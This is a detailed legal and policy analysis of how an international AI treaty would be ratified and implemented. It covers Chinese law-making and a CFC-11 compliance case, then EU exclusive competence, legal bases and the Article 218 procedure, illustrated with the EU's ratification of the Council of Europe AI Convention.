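If no existing offence covered an executive who hid a serious AI incident, China would have to pass a law creating one before it could imprison anyone for doing so. The legislature cannot delegate the power to create offences or authorise detention to the State Council, but it can delegate some power over property and trade. For example, if a treaty required governments to take chips away from a developer that broke the rules, the Standing Committee could authorise the State Council to regulate part of the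 matter before a law was passed, normally for no more than five years. The sovereignty entry is vague, but it could well cover a foreign inspector's right to enter a building.

Passing a law also takes longer than voting on a treaty. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three sessions before voting, and it usually publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment. It meets about every two months, so even a bill that meets no delays takes around four months from its first reading. Two sessions are enough if there is broad agreement, and one is enough in an emergency or for an uncontroversial bill that is narrow or only amends an existing law. The WAICO agreement, by contrast, passed in a single session. China could easily ratify an AI treaty before passing the law to implement it, and no general rule of Chinese law prevents this.

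### State Council regulations and ministry rules

The State Council can act faster. Under Article 72 of the Legislation Law, it can make regulations to implement laws. It can also regulate subjects within its own administrative powers under the constitution without needing a specific law. A State Council regulation could therefore require developers to notify officials before a large training run, set a deadline for reporting incidents, and set fines for companies that ignore either duty. That would probably be enough to implement the notification and incident-reporting parts of the specimen agreement.

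Ministries have much less freedom. Under Article 91, a ministry rule may not add to anyone's obligations or to the ministry's own powers without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Where no law or regulation covers a violation, a ministry can set a fine, but the State Council usually caps it at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer. When a subject falls within the powers of two or more ministries, as AI does, they must issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation.

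Officials sometimes carry out treaty obligations through documents less formal than statutes. In 2017 the State Council's general office issued a plan to ban imports of foreign waste, a trade that the Basel Convention on hazardous waste covers. *China and Global Environmental Governance* explains that officials use such documents because turning treaty obligations into statute takes time.

United Nations sanctions take effect by the shortest route. Under Article 35 of the Foreign Relations Law, the Foreign Ministry publishes a notice of a binding Security Council resolution, and every organisation and individual in Chinese territory must comply with it. The notices are binding only because a law makes them so. No such provision exists for AI treaties, but the legislature could pass a short law obliging developers to follow official notices issued under an AI treaty. This would suit technical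 details that change often, such as a compute threshold.

### Dualist, monist or mixed

Scholars disagree about what to call this system, and the evidence is mixed. In *国际条约在中国法律体系中的地位* (The Status of International Treaties in China's Legal System, 2010), Zhao Jianwen argues that treaties in force for China are already part of its legal system and rank below the constitution but above statutes. Zhao points out that dozens of Chinese laws require courts to apply treaties and that courts have long done so. On this view, which is close to monism, all these treaties are law, although some apply directly and others need legislation first.

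Mo argues instead that Article 30 supports the dualist view because it distinguishes international law from domestic law. In Mo's view, international rules apply in China only to the extent that the domestic system accepts them, though Mo concedes that some customary international law is binding in its own right.

Both sides can cite the statutory clauses that give treaties priority. Zhao treats them as evidence of a general rule, while a dualist would reply that courts apply treaties only because a statute requires it. Events after 2021 give the dualist reply some support. If treaties were automatically part of Chinese law, the loss of the civil law clause should have made no difference, yet the Supreme People's Court issued new rules and based them on domestic statutes. But the court also extended treaty priority to fields where no statute provides for it, which a strict dualist court would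 not have done.

Some scholars infer a treaty's rank from the body that approved it, so that a treaty approved by the Standing Committee would rank equally with a law. *China and Global Environmental Governance* questions this because no statute supports it. Others would rather change the constitution. *条约入宪基本问题研究* (The Essential Issues on the Status of Treaties Should be Introduced in the Constitution) describes the present arrangement, which relies on clauses that the legislature can repeal, as "automatic temporary" incorporation. It proposes making incorporation permanent, while separating treaties that courts can apply directly from those that need legislation.

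China's approach is probably best described as "mixed", with the mix of monism and dualism varying by field. Liu (2023), in *Some Thoughts and Recommendations for Stepping up Legislation in the Foreign-Related Field*, calls the status of treaties inconclusive. The label would make little difference to most of an AI treaty, since monist states need implementing legislation too. Hong Kong's position is clearer because it keeps the common law's dualist approach. An AI treaty that put duties on companies there would normally need local legislation as well.

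### A measured test: the ban on CFC-11

Companies may break the rules that implement a treaty, and compliance inside China is usually hard to measure from outside. CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam, is an exception. It destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, banned its production worldwide from 2010. China had implemented the treaty with a State Council regulation that also took effect in 2010, so it had the required rules in place.

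After 2012, the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere began to fall more slowly than it should have. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) looked for the source using two monitoring stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations measure the air many times a day, and polluted air shows up as spikes above the steady background level of clean ocean air. According to their account for Dialogue Earth, the researchers used weather data to simulate how pollution plumes travel, then worked backwards to find the pattern of emissions that best explained the spikes. They did this with four separate modelling systems so that the result would not depend on any one of them.

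Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes either way (one standard deviation). The increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The stations detect only emissions, and old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades. But those leaks should not suddenly increase by thousands of tonnes, so new production was the likelier explanation. Later measurements supported this explanation by showing that emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories often make alongside it, were also higher than expected after 2013.

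Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, give or take 1,000. That was about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 annual level, give or take 3,000, and also below the 7,200 tonnes a year emitted in 2008–2012, before the rise. Global emissions fell too, and Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* reports that eastern China probably accounted for about 60 per cent of that fall.

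In between, Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sent the head of an insulation company to prison for ten months for using CFC-11, in what officials called the country's first criminal case of this kind. The court convicted the executive of the general crime of polluting the environment, because a State Council regulation cannot create a crime.

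The crackdown does not seem to account for the whole fall. Carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 emissions declined one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already falling in 2017–2018. The global anomaly became public only in May 2018. Publicity and enforcement probably helped, but some producers may have stopped earlier for other reasons, such as the wider campaign against polluting factories at the time.

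The measurements have other limits. The two stations are sensitive to only part of China, home to about 35 per cent of its population, so they could miss illegal production further west. Their data cannot be used to identify the company or industry responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the case against foam makers came from reporting by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times. According to the University of Bristol, eastern China did not account for all of the world's unexpected emissions. Nobody knows where the rest came from, because few other regions have suitable stations nearby.

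The failure was most likely local. Beijing relied on local environment officials to find violations of its ban, many of them at small workshops, but the local governments that paid those officials also wanted the jobs and tax revenue. The measurements cannot show who in government knew, but China's obligations under international law are the same either way. Related chemicals may still be a problem. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022 and exploration of potential new sources* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that eastern China still emitted about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, more than a decade after the phase-out of uses that release it into the air. Some of these emissions may be legal, because factories are still allowed to use the chemical to make others.

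Beijing might find it easier to secure local compliance for frontier AI, since a few large, well-known companies do most of the work and it can supervise them directly. Outsiders would find violations harder to detect. CFC-11 drifts across borders and has no natural source, yet scientists took about five years to report the anomaly and another year to trace much of it to eastern China. By 2019 the illegal production had probably left up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in the region's foam and equipment, much of which will leak out over the coming decades. A training run emits nothing comparable. Analysts can use satellite images to identify a data centre and estimate its power use, but not to tell whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold without notifying anyone.

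## The EU: when the Union alone may conclude an AI agreement

The European Union, unlike a state such as China, has only the powers that its member states, now 27, have given it in two founding treaties, the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Before the EU can approve an AI agreement, its institutions must therefore decide whether the agreement is a matter for the Union, the member states or both.

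The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates most of its treaties and tends to argue that the Union has the power to conclude them alone. The Council of the European Union (the Council), where ministers from the 27 governments vote, has often sided with the member states. The Council of Europe, which drew up the AI Convention, is a separate body. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg decides these disputes, and the Commission has won most of the important ones.

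### How EU legislation creates treaty-making power

Article 216(1) TFEU determines when the EU may conclude an agreement at all. The EU may do so if the founding treaties or a binding EU act provide for the agreement, if it is necessary to achieve one of the EU's objectives, or if it is likely to affect "common rules" or alter their scope. In practice, common rules are EU legislation.

Article 3 TFEU determines whether the member states may act too. Article 3(1) gives the EU sole power over a few whole fields, including trade policy (the common commercial policy). Article 3(2) also gives it the sole power to conclude a treaty (exclusive external competence) in three situations: an EU legislative act provides for the treaty, the EU needs the treaty to exercise an internal power, or concluding it "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Most arguments about AI treaties concern the third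 situation.

That wording comes from a dispute over lorry drivers' hours. In 1962 five of the six member states signed a European agreement on the work of road transport crews, but it never received enough ratifications to take effect. While governments were renegotiating it, the European Community, the EU's predecessor, passed a regulation on drivers' hours in March 1969. A year later the Council agreed that the six states would finish the talks and join the agreement themselves, and the Commission sued the Council.

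The result was the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, AETR, Case 22/70* (1971), which lawyers writing in English call ERTA. Although the Community's founding treaty gave it no express power to make transport agreements, the Court held that the 1969 regulation had created one. It also held that member states, acting alone or together, could no longer take on obligations towards other countries that affected the Community's rules. The Commission still lost the case. The talks had begun before the regulation existed, and changing negotiators midway might have made them fail, so the Court treated the six states as acting on the Community's behalf.

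### When a treaty affects common rules

A treaty can affect EU rules without contradicting them, as the Court explained in *European Commission v Council of European Union* (Case C-114/12, 2014). The case concerned another planned Council of Europe convention, on broadcasters' rights, which the Council and the member states had decided to negotiate jointly with the Commission. Five governments defended that decision, arguing that the convention might go beyond EU law, for example by protecting signals before broadcast or requiring criminal penalties.

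The Court annulled the decision. It held that the EU has exclusive competence over a treaty that falls within an area EU rules already largely cover, even if the treaty and the rules do not coincide fully. Those rules can be spread over several laws. A treaty that extends them also alters their scope, so a right that EU law limited to wireless retransmission could not be extended to internet retransmission without the EU. But whoever claims exclusive competence must prove it through a specific analysis of the treaty and the EU law in force.

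Less than six weeks later, in *Opinion 1/13 of the Court* (2014), the Court considered a 1980 convention on child abduction. The Commission had asked whether member states could accept new countries into the convention without EU authorisation. The Court answered that they could not, because an EU regulation already covered much of the same subject matter. It added that the analysis must consider how the EU rules and the treaty are likely to develop, and whether the treaty could undermine the uniform application of those rules.

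The test also covers EU rules that leave member states some choice. The Marrakesh Treaty requires copyright exceptions so that blind people can get accessible copies of books. EU copyright law already allowed, but did not require, member states to create such exceptions, so some governments argued that the choice was still theirs. In its *Opinion Marrakesh Treaty* (Opinion 3/15, 2017), the Court of Justice held that the EU alone could conclude the treaty, because states would have to introduce the exceptions within a field that EU law had harmonised.

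However, the EU's competence is not exclusive if the EU rules and the treaty both set only minimum requirements. A state can then follow whichever standard is stricter without breaking the other.

### The Council of Europe AI Convention

The Council of the European Union applied the test to AI in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the Council of Europe AI Convention for the EU. It gives its reasoning in recital 5, one of the numbered paragraphs before the decision's articles. Because the convention's scope and main provisions "coincide to a large extent" with the AI Act, concluding it may affect common rules. The EU therefore has exclusive competence, and "only the Union should become a party". The Council also takes into account EU laws on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and product liability, as the broadcasting judgment allows.

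The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) compares the convention and the AI Act in more detail. Both take their definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both cover public bodies and private companies, sort AI systems by risk, and exclude activities that are exclusively for national security, military purposes or research.

The convention and the AI Act overlap less than the Commission suggests. The convention excludes research but still covers some risky testing, while the AI Act mostly exempts research on unreleased systems. The AI Act's heaviest duties also apply only to certain high-risk uses and powerful models, while the convention's principles apply to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These gaps probably don't matter, because the Court requires only a large overlap.

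The exception for minimum standards, potentially a better objection, does not apply because it requires both the convention and the EU rules to set minimum standards. The Commission describes the convention as a common minimum standard, but the AI Act generally harmonises national law fully, so member states cannot add stricter rules on the matters it covers. The EU's discrimination directives do set minimum requirements, and on their own they would have been a weak basis for exclusive competence.

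Negotiators worked on the convention from June 2022 to March 2024, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, only five weeks before the EU signed. In 1971 the Court had let the states finish a negotiation that began before the Community's rules existed. By 2022, though, the Commission had already proposed the AI Act, and Opinion 1/13 allows the EU to count foreseeable rules when it claims the power to conclude an agreement alone.

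The question of who may conclude the next AI treaty is still open. Under recital 8, the institutions should assess the division of powers afresh for any future agreement, "including in the area of AI", and for any amendment to the convention itself. This adds little legally, because the Court already requires a specific analysis each time. Under the same recital, it is also "of the utmost importance" that the Union and its member states can keep playing a direct and active role. This wording is a political signal that governments do not regard the convention as a precedent for handing AI diplomacy to the Commission. Both statements were already in the Commission's proposal, so the Commission had evidently accepted the point before the Council voted.

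### The specimen agreement, duty by duty

The duty to notify before a large training run falls mostly within the EU's exclusive competence. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models above a compute threshold to notify the Commission. The specimen agreement would require them to notify their government, possibly at a different threshold. A member state that joined alone would therefore be promising other countries a system that competes with the EU's own.

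It is harder to show that the EU alone may conclude an agreement covering models trained purely for research, because the AI Act may not apply to them and a government could argue that there are no common rules to affect. The EU would probably win that argument for civilian research. In the broadcasting case, Poland pointed out that the convention might define "broadcasting organisation" broadly enough to include internet broadcasters. The Court of Justice replied that such a definition would change the scope of the whole body of EU rules on broadcasters. A treaty that extended the AI Act's notification duty to research models would have much the same effect. Models that a defence ministry trains for its own use are different, because the AI Act does not cover them and Article 4(2) TEU leaves national security to each member state.

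Incident reporting is the easiest case of the four duties. The AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents, and a treaty with its own deadline and definition of "serious" would plainly affect those requirements.

Inspections fit the AI Act worst. The Act lets EU regulators evaluate models, but it does not give international inspectors access to sites. The Commission could argue that inspecting a commercial data centre is only a way of checking that developers have met their notification and reporting duties, and so belongs with those duties. That argument seems reasonable for a site that serves only commercial customers, but it is weak for one that also runs work for an army or an intelligence service, and a large cloud provider may well put both kinds of customer in the same building. Drafters who want the EU to conclude the agreement alone would have to exclude sensitive sites,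 which would leave a rather large gap in what inspectors could check.

Export licensing belongs to the EU for a different reason, which is that Article 3(1) reserves all of trade policy to it. The EU would therefore be exclusively competent even if it had no legislation on chips. In 1995 the Court held, in two cases about German exporters, that licensing of dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) is part of trade policy even when its purpose is security. The EU's regulation on dual-use exports also covers electronic transfers of software and technology, although national authorities issue most of the licences. Model weights would fit into this system more easily than inspections fit into the AI Act.

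Only states can be parties to the specimen agreement, so the EU could not join it as drafted. The child abduction convention had the same restriction, and the Court of Justice held that this did not affect who has the power. If the EU cannot join a treaty that falls within its competence, its member states can join in the EU's interest, but they need its authorisation first. It would be simpler to let the EU sign, as the Council of Europe did with its AI Convention.

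### Internal market, trade or foreign policy

Every Council decision on a treaty must cite a legal basis, the article of the founding treaties that gives the EU power over the subject. There are three main candidates for an AI agreement. Article 114 TFEU covers the internal market and lets the EU harmonise national rules so that products and services can move freely between member states. Article 207 TFEU covers trade policy. Article 37 TEU covers agreements in the common foreign and security policy. The choice of legal basis determines how the Council votes and whether the European Parliament has a veto.

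| Main subject of the treaty | Legal basis | Vote in the Council | Role of the Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI products and services | Article 114 TFEU | Qualified majority | Must consent |
| Trade, including export licences | Article 207 TFEU | Normally a qualified majority | Must consent |
| Foreign and security policy alone | Article 37 TEU | Unanimity | No vote, but a right to information |

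A qualified majority is normally 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Unanimity gives each government a veto, though a government can also abstain.

The Council cannot choose whichever voting rule it prefers. The Court looks for a treaty's main purpose or component, which lawyers call its centre of gravity, and ignores anything incidental. Two components can each have their own legal basis only if they are inextricably linked, neither is incidental, and the procedures are compatible.

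Two of the leading cases arose from the EU's naval operation against Somali pirates, which needed somewhere to put suspects on trial. In *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2014), the Parliament asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on an agreement that let the navy hand suspects to Mauritius. The Council had concluded the agreement under foreign policy, without the Parliament's consent. The Parliament accepted that foreign policy was the main purpose, but argued that the agreement also touched on police cooperation and development, so it did not relate "exclusively" to foreign policy. The Court rejected this argument. It held that the legal basis of the decision determines the procedure, so incidental aims do not give the Parliament a vote.

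The Parliament won the case anyway. Article 218(10) TFEU entitles it to immediate and full information at every stage of making a treaty, and, as Peers (2014) notes, the Council had told it about the decision more than three months late. The Court annulled the decision but kept its effects in place. The Council had argued that the Court had no jurisdiction because the founding treaties largely exclude it from foreign policy. The Court read that exclusion narrowly and held that it could still review the procedure.

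In the second case, which the CML CMI Database summarises, the Parliament argued that a similar agreement with Tanzania had two purposes, foreign policy and cooperation between courts and police. The Court disagreed in 2016, finding that the agreement's centre of gravity was foreign policy because it existed only to support the naval operation. But the Court again ruled against the Council for failing to inform the Parliament properly.

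In *Commission v Council (Accord avec le Kazakhstan)* (2018), the Court applied the test and rejected a foreign-policy legal basis. The EU's partnership agreement with Kazakhstan has 287 articles, mostly on trade and development. A few concern security, including arms control and exports of dual-use goods. The Council had added a foreign-policy basis to a decision on the partnership's committees, which required a unanimous vote. The Court annulled the decision because the security articles were few and only declared what the two sides would cooperate on, without specifying how.

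The Council then split a similar decision on Armenia in two, adopting the trade and development part by qualified majority and the foreign-policy part by unanimity. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 2 September 2021* (2021), the Court annulled both parts because the agreement must be judged as a whole. France had argued that the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh gave the agreement a security character. The judges accepted that context can matter but found that the agreement contained no concrete measure to deal with the conflict.

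The Council of the EU chose Article 114, which is also the main legal basis of the AI Act, for the Council of Europe AI Convention. Trade policy was a conceivable alternative. The Council had used Article 114 for an earlier Council of Europe convention, on the protection of pay television and similar services, but EU Law Radar reports that the Court annulled that decision in 2013 because the convention principally concerned trade. A similar challenge to the AI Convention decision would probably have failed, because that convention is about human rights and does little to promote or regulate trade.

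The specimen agreement is a harder case because its duties are binding and specific. The Council could not dismiss export licensing or inspections as incidental, the way the Court did with the security clauses in the Kazakhstan agreement. If the agreement covered only civilian AI, Articles 114 and 207 together would seem to be the best legal basis. They are easy to combine because both normally require a qualified majority and the Parliament's consent.

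If the agreement's central purpose were instead to stop states from building military AI, with inspectors in defence laboratories, it would fall mainly under foreign and security policy. A single government could then block EU approval, and the Parliament could lose its vote. A preamble about the dangers of an arms race would not be enough to cause this, because the Court looks at a treaty's content as well as its aims. If foreign policy and market rules were equally important and the procedures could be combined, the Council would probably have to act unanimously and also obtain the Parliament's consent, which is the hardest route.

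### Competence that grows with legislation

Under this case law, the EU's sole power to make AI treaties grows each time it passes an AI law. In 2018, before the AI Act, member states could probably have accepted the specimen agreement's notification and reporting duties themselves. Any loss of that freedom since then comes from EU legislation, because the founding treaties have not been amended to remove it.

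The argument for this result goes back to ERTA, where the Court of Justice held that separate commitments by member states on matters covered by common rules were incompatible with a single common market and the uniform application of Community law. For example, if France could promise Japan one deadline for reporting AI incidents while Germany promised Canada another, developers would no longer face a single set of rules, and governments could use treaties to undo what they had agreed in Brussels.

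Many member states think the Court has taken this too far. In the child abduction case, 19 governments and the Council argued against exclusive competence, and only Italy sided with the Commission and the Parliament. By 2011 member states had made more than 300 declarations accepting new countries into the child abduction convention without the EU authorisation the Commission considered necessary. The Commission had not taken any member state to court over it.

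Their main objection is that the EU has only the powers its members have given it, and that a law covering most of a subject should not give it power over the rest. They also rely on Protocol 25 to the founding treaties, which limits the EU's use of a shared power to "those elements governed by the Union act in question", not the whole area. In the broadcasting case, the Council and several governments cited the protocol to argue that the old test of an area "largely covered" by EU rules had not survived the Lisbon Treaty, which rewrote the founding treaties in 2009. The Court replied that the protocol concerns only Article 2(2) TFEU, on shared powers, and not Article 3(2). This is a defensible reading of the protocol's wording, but it leaves the states with very little of the protection that many of them thought they had negotiated.

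Academic critics have made similar complaints. Beaumont's *A Critical Analysis of the Judicial Activism of the Court of Justice* presents the child abduction opinion as judges extending EU power. France, Greece and Poland had argued that the EU had no power over the matter, exclusive or otherwise, and the Court dealt with that question in two paragraphs. Wolters Kluwer's *It takes one to tango* objects that after the broadcasting judgment the mere possibility of an effect on EU law is enough to exclude the member states. The judgment is open to this criticism because the Court relied on changes that the broadcasting convention might make to EU rules, but dismissed some of the governments' examples as hypothetical or unproven.

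The Court requires a detailed comparison every time, so passing one AI law does not give the EU exclusive power over all AI agreements. But the test gives a member state that wants its own seat at future AI negotiations a reason to oppose new EU legislation on AI, or to insist on minimum standards only, even if it likes the content. Repealing legislation could return power to the member states, because the analysis depends on the EU law in force and its foreseeable development. If the EU dropped the AI Act's notification duty and planned nothing to replace it, member states would have a much better case for accepting the specimen agreement's version themselves.

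## The EU procedure from negotiating mandate to binding law

When the EU has the power to conclude an AI agreement, it follows Article 218 TFEU. Under that article (*Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2020), the Commission normally negotiates and the Council takes the decisions, usually with the European Parliament's consent. The Council of Europe AI Convention has been through every step, which took three years and nine months from the Commission's request for a mandate to ratification.

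| Step | Who acts | Voting rule | Date for the AI Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to open talks | Commission | No Council vote | 18 August 2022 |
| Negotiating mandate | Council | Qualified majority | 21 November 2022 |
| Negotiation | Commission | No Council vote | Ended 17 May 2024 |
| Decision to sign | Council | Qualified majority | 28 August 2024 |
| Signature | Commission | No Council vote | 5 September 2024 |
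| Proposal to conclude | Commission | No Council vote | 3 June 2025 |
| Consent | Parliament | Majority of votes cast | 11 March 2026 |
| Conclusion | Council | Qualified majority | 21 April 2026 |
| Deposit of the instrument (ratification) | EU | No Council vote | 15 May 2026 |

The Council needs unanimity instead of a qualified majority in four cases:

- the treaty covers a field, such as taxation, in which the EU needs unanimity to pass its own laws;
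- it is an association agreement, which sets up a close long-term partnership with another country;
- it is an economic cooperation agreement with a country that is a candidate for EU membership;
- it provides for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member state must also approve.

Article 207 adds a few more cases, for trade agreements, in which every government must give its support. A treaty on civilian AI would normally fall outside all of these cases, but the same rules would need every government's support if they were placed in an association agreement.

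### The negotiating mandate

The Commission first recommends that the Council open negotiations. If a treaty is mainly about foreign and security policy, the High Representative, who runs the EU's diplomacy, makes the recommendation instead. The Council then authorises the talks and names the negotiator. It can also issue negotiating directives and appoint a committee of national officials for the negotiator to consult.

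The Council can rewrite a recommendation by qualified majority, whereas it normally needs unanimity to amend a formal Commission proposal. It used that freedom in 2022, when the Czech government, which then chaired most Council meetings, offered two versions of the mandate in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Both confined the Commission to matters within the EU's exclusive competence, but they differed over national security, which the convention's first draft covered. Option A reserved the subject to member states and acknowledged that the talks fell partly within their powers. Option B left out that acknowledgement and required the Commission to keep national security out of the convention, just as the proposed AI Act excluded it from its own scope.

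The final mandate, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), was closer to option A and left member states free to sign and ratify the convention themselves.

In a statement accompanying the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission called the limit to exclusive competence legally incorrect, because other matters within the EU's powers might come up during the talks. It also argued that the mandate should not have cited Article 114, because nobody can determine a treaty's legal basis before knowing its content. It still accepted the mandate, while reserving its rights, because it expected the whole convention to fall within exclusive competence.

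The limit mattered little for this convention, but it would cause more difficulty for the specimen agreement. The Commission could negotiate the notification and reporting duties, while the member states would probably have to negotiate inspections of data centres that have military customers, in the same talks and on the same text.

### Signature, consent and conclusion

The negotiator proposes signing the treaty, and the Council authorises the signature. The Council can also decide to apply the treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The Parliament has no vote on either decision.

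The Council needs the Parliament's consent before it can conclude association agreements, the agreement on accession to the European Convention on Human Rights, agreements with important budgetary implications, and agreements that set up a specific institutional framework for cooperation. It also needs consent for treaties in fields where the two legislate together, as they did for the AI Act. The Parliament can accept or reject a treaty but cannot amend it. It has no deadline unless it agrees on one with the Council in an urgent case.

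For other treaties, except those purely on foreign and security policy, the Council only has to consult the Parliament. The Council can set a time limit for the Parliament's opinion and go ahead if none arrives by then.

### Where the 617 days went

The EU ratified the AI Convention 617 days after signing it. The largest part of that time, 271 days, passed before the Commission proposed conclusion. Most of the recitals in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) match, almost word for word, those in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024), so drafting cannot explain the delay. The Commission gave no reason in the proposal. A new Commission took office in December 2024, which may account for some of the wait, but it then took another six months to make the proposal.

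The Council took 56 days to request the Parliament's consent. It agreed on the request by written procedure between 23 and 28 July 2025, just before the summer break.

The Parliament then took 225 days. On 12 September it appointed two rapporteurs, the members who prepare a file for the others. The committees on the internal market and on civil liberties handled the convention jointly. The culture committee sent a supportive letter in December. According to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), the two lead committees voted for consent on 27 January 2026, by 77 votes to 19 with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament voted 43 days later.

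The Council adopted its decision after another 41 days. Kaja Kallas, who chairs the meetings of foreign ministers, signed it, although telecommunications ministers normally deal with AI. The Council therefore probably passed the decision without debate. The EU deposited its instrument 24 days later, during a meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, as CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* reports.

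Nobody reopened the text during the 617 days, and the EU needed no new law before ratifying. Most of the time seems to have been spent waiting for the next institution to act. Article 218 sets no minimum periods, so the EU could move much faster on a treaty it considered urgent. A treaty that required changes to the AI Act could easily take longer.

### What the opponents objected to

The Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that opposition came almost entirely from the right. Patriots for Europe cast 56 of the votes against, and Europe of Sovereign Nations cast 25. Most European Conservatives and Reformists abstained. Every voting member of the centre-right, socialist, liberal and green groups voted in favour.

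A roll call does not record why members voted as they did. Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations generally oppose transfers of power to the EU, which is one plausible reason for their votes. Another is dislike of AI regulation, but the evidence for that is mixed. In June 2026 the Parliament approved the AI Omnibus, a law meant to simplify parts of the AI Act. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the Patriots refused to support the final compromise, though they may have thought it did not simplify enough.

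The Council voted on signature in August 2024, with 24 governments in favour and 3 abstaining. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) includes statements from Portugal and France. Both welcomed or accepted the convention but objected to the EU becoming a party without them.

Portugal argued that the convention involved shared powers, especially on matters that the AI Act leaves out. It pointed out that the convention's national security exclusion is incomplete, because states must still respect human rights and democratic institutions in their security work. France was more concerned with votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body the convention creates to consider amendments and recommend how to interpret the text. With a single vote there, the EU would have the same weight as Andorra if Andorra ratified. France wanted either 27 votes for the EU or permission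 for the member states to join too.

### Asking the Court for an opinion

Under Article 218(11), a member state with doubts like Portugal's can ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the founding treaties, as can the Parliament, the Council or the Commission. The question can concern the agreement's content or who has the power to conclude it. No institution or government appears to have asked about the AI Convention.

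The request has to come early enough for the Court to answer before the EU concludes the agreement, because a request does not automatically stop the Council from going ahead. In 1995 the Court declined to answer Germany's request about an agreement on banana imports because the EU had concluded the agreement in the meantime.

If the Court's opinion is negative, the agreement cannot enter into force for the EU unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the founding treaties. Every member state must agree to a treaty revision, so in practice the EU has to renegotiate. In 2017 the Court found that a draft agreement on sharing airline passenger data with Canada violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The Parliament had asked for that opinion before deciding whether to consent. The EU and Canada signed a revised agreement only in 2024.

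The specimen agreement could face similar problems if incident reports contained users' conversations and governments passed the reports on to countries with weak data protection. The EU would be wise to ask the Court for an opinion before concluding the agreement, even if this caused a delay of a year or two.

### Positions in treaty bodies

After concluding a treaty, the EU often has to take positions on decisions that the treaty's own bodies are about to make. Article 218(9) provides a shorter procedure for this. The Commission or the High Representative makes a proposal and the Council adopts the position, normally by qualified majority. The Parliament must be informed but does not vote. The same procedure applies when the EU suspends a treaty.

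The Council must use this procedure when a treaty body is to adopt "acts having legal effects". In 2014, in a case about an international wine organisation, the Court held that these can include non-binding recommendations if they can decisively influence EU legislation. The Council has already applied the procedure to a non-binding Council of Europe recommendation about equality and AI. The Commission proposed a position on 19 September 2025, and the text was ready for adoption by 11 November, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025).

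Changes to a treaty's institutional framework fall outside Article 218(9) and need the full procedure. But Article 218(7) lets the Council authorise the negotiator in advance to accept certain modifications, if the treaty allows them to be made through a simplified procedure or by a treaty body. This would suit the specimen agreement's compute threshold, which will need frequent updates, but the Parliament would not vote on later changes to the threshold it had consented to.

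The AI Convention's Conference of the Parties must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the convention's entry into force. The EU will ask for 27 votes, which any other party could block. If one does, the Commission should propose letting the member states accede alongside the EU, under recital 6 of Decision 2026/1080. The Commission had been less definite in 2024, when it promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action". Even if the EU gets 27 votes, the Commission will have to involve the Council in forming every position and stay silent on national security.

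### What a concluded treaty does in EU law

Under Article 216(2) TFEU, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and the member states. The Court has held since 1974 that such an agreement becomes an integral part of EU law when it enters into force. National parliaments do not have to pass an act for this to happen. The AI Convention does not have this effect yet because it is not in force.

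EU agreements rank below the founding treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is why the Court could stop the agreement with Canada. They rank above regulations and directives, including the AI Act. If an amendment to the AI Act contradicted the AI Convention, the convention would in principle prevail.

In practice, courts will often refuse to enforce that ranking. For direct effect, the Court requires a clear and unconditional obligation in a treaty whose nature and purpose allow individuals to rely on it. It usually applies much the same test before it will strike down EU legislation for breaching a treaty. In 2008 shipping organisations argued that a directive on pollution from ships contradicted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Court accepted that the convention bound the EU and ranked above the directive, but refused to check the directive against it because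 the convention was not meant to give rights directly to individuals.

The AI Convention would very probably fail the test too, because it usually requires parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, which depends on further action. A person in Lisbon whose loan application was rejected by an AI system could not sue the bank under the convention and would need to rely on the AI Act, data protection law or a Portuguese statute.

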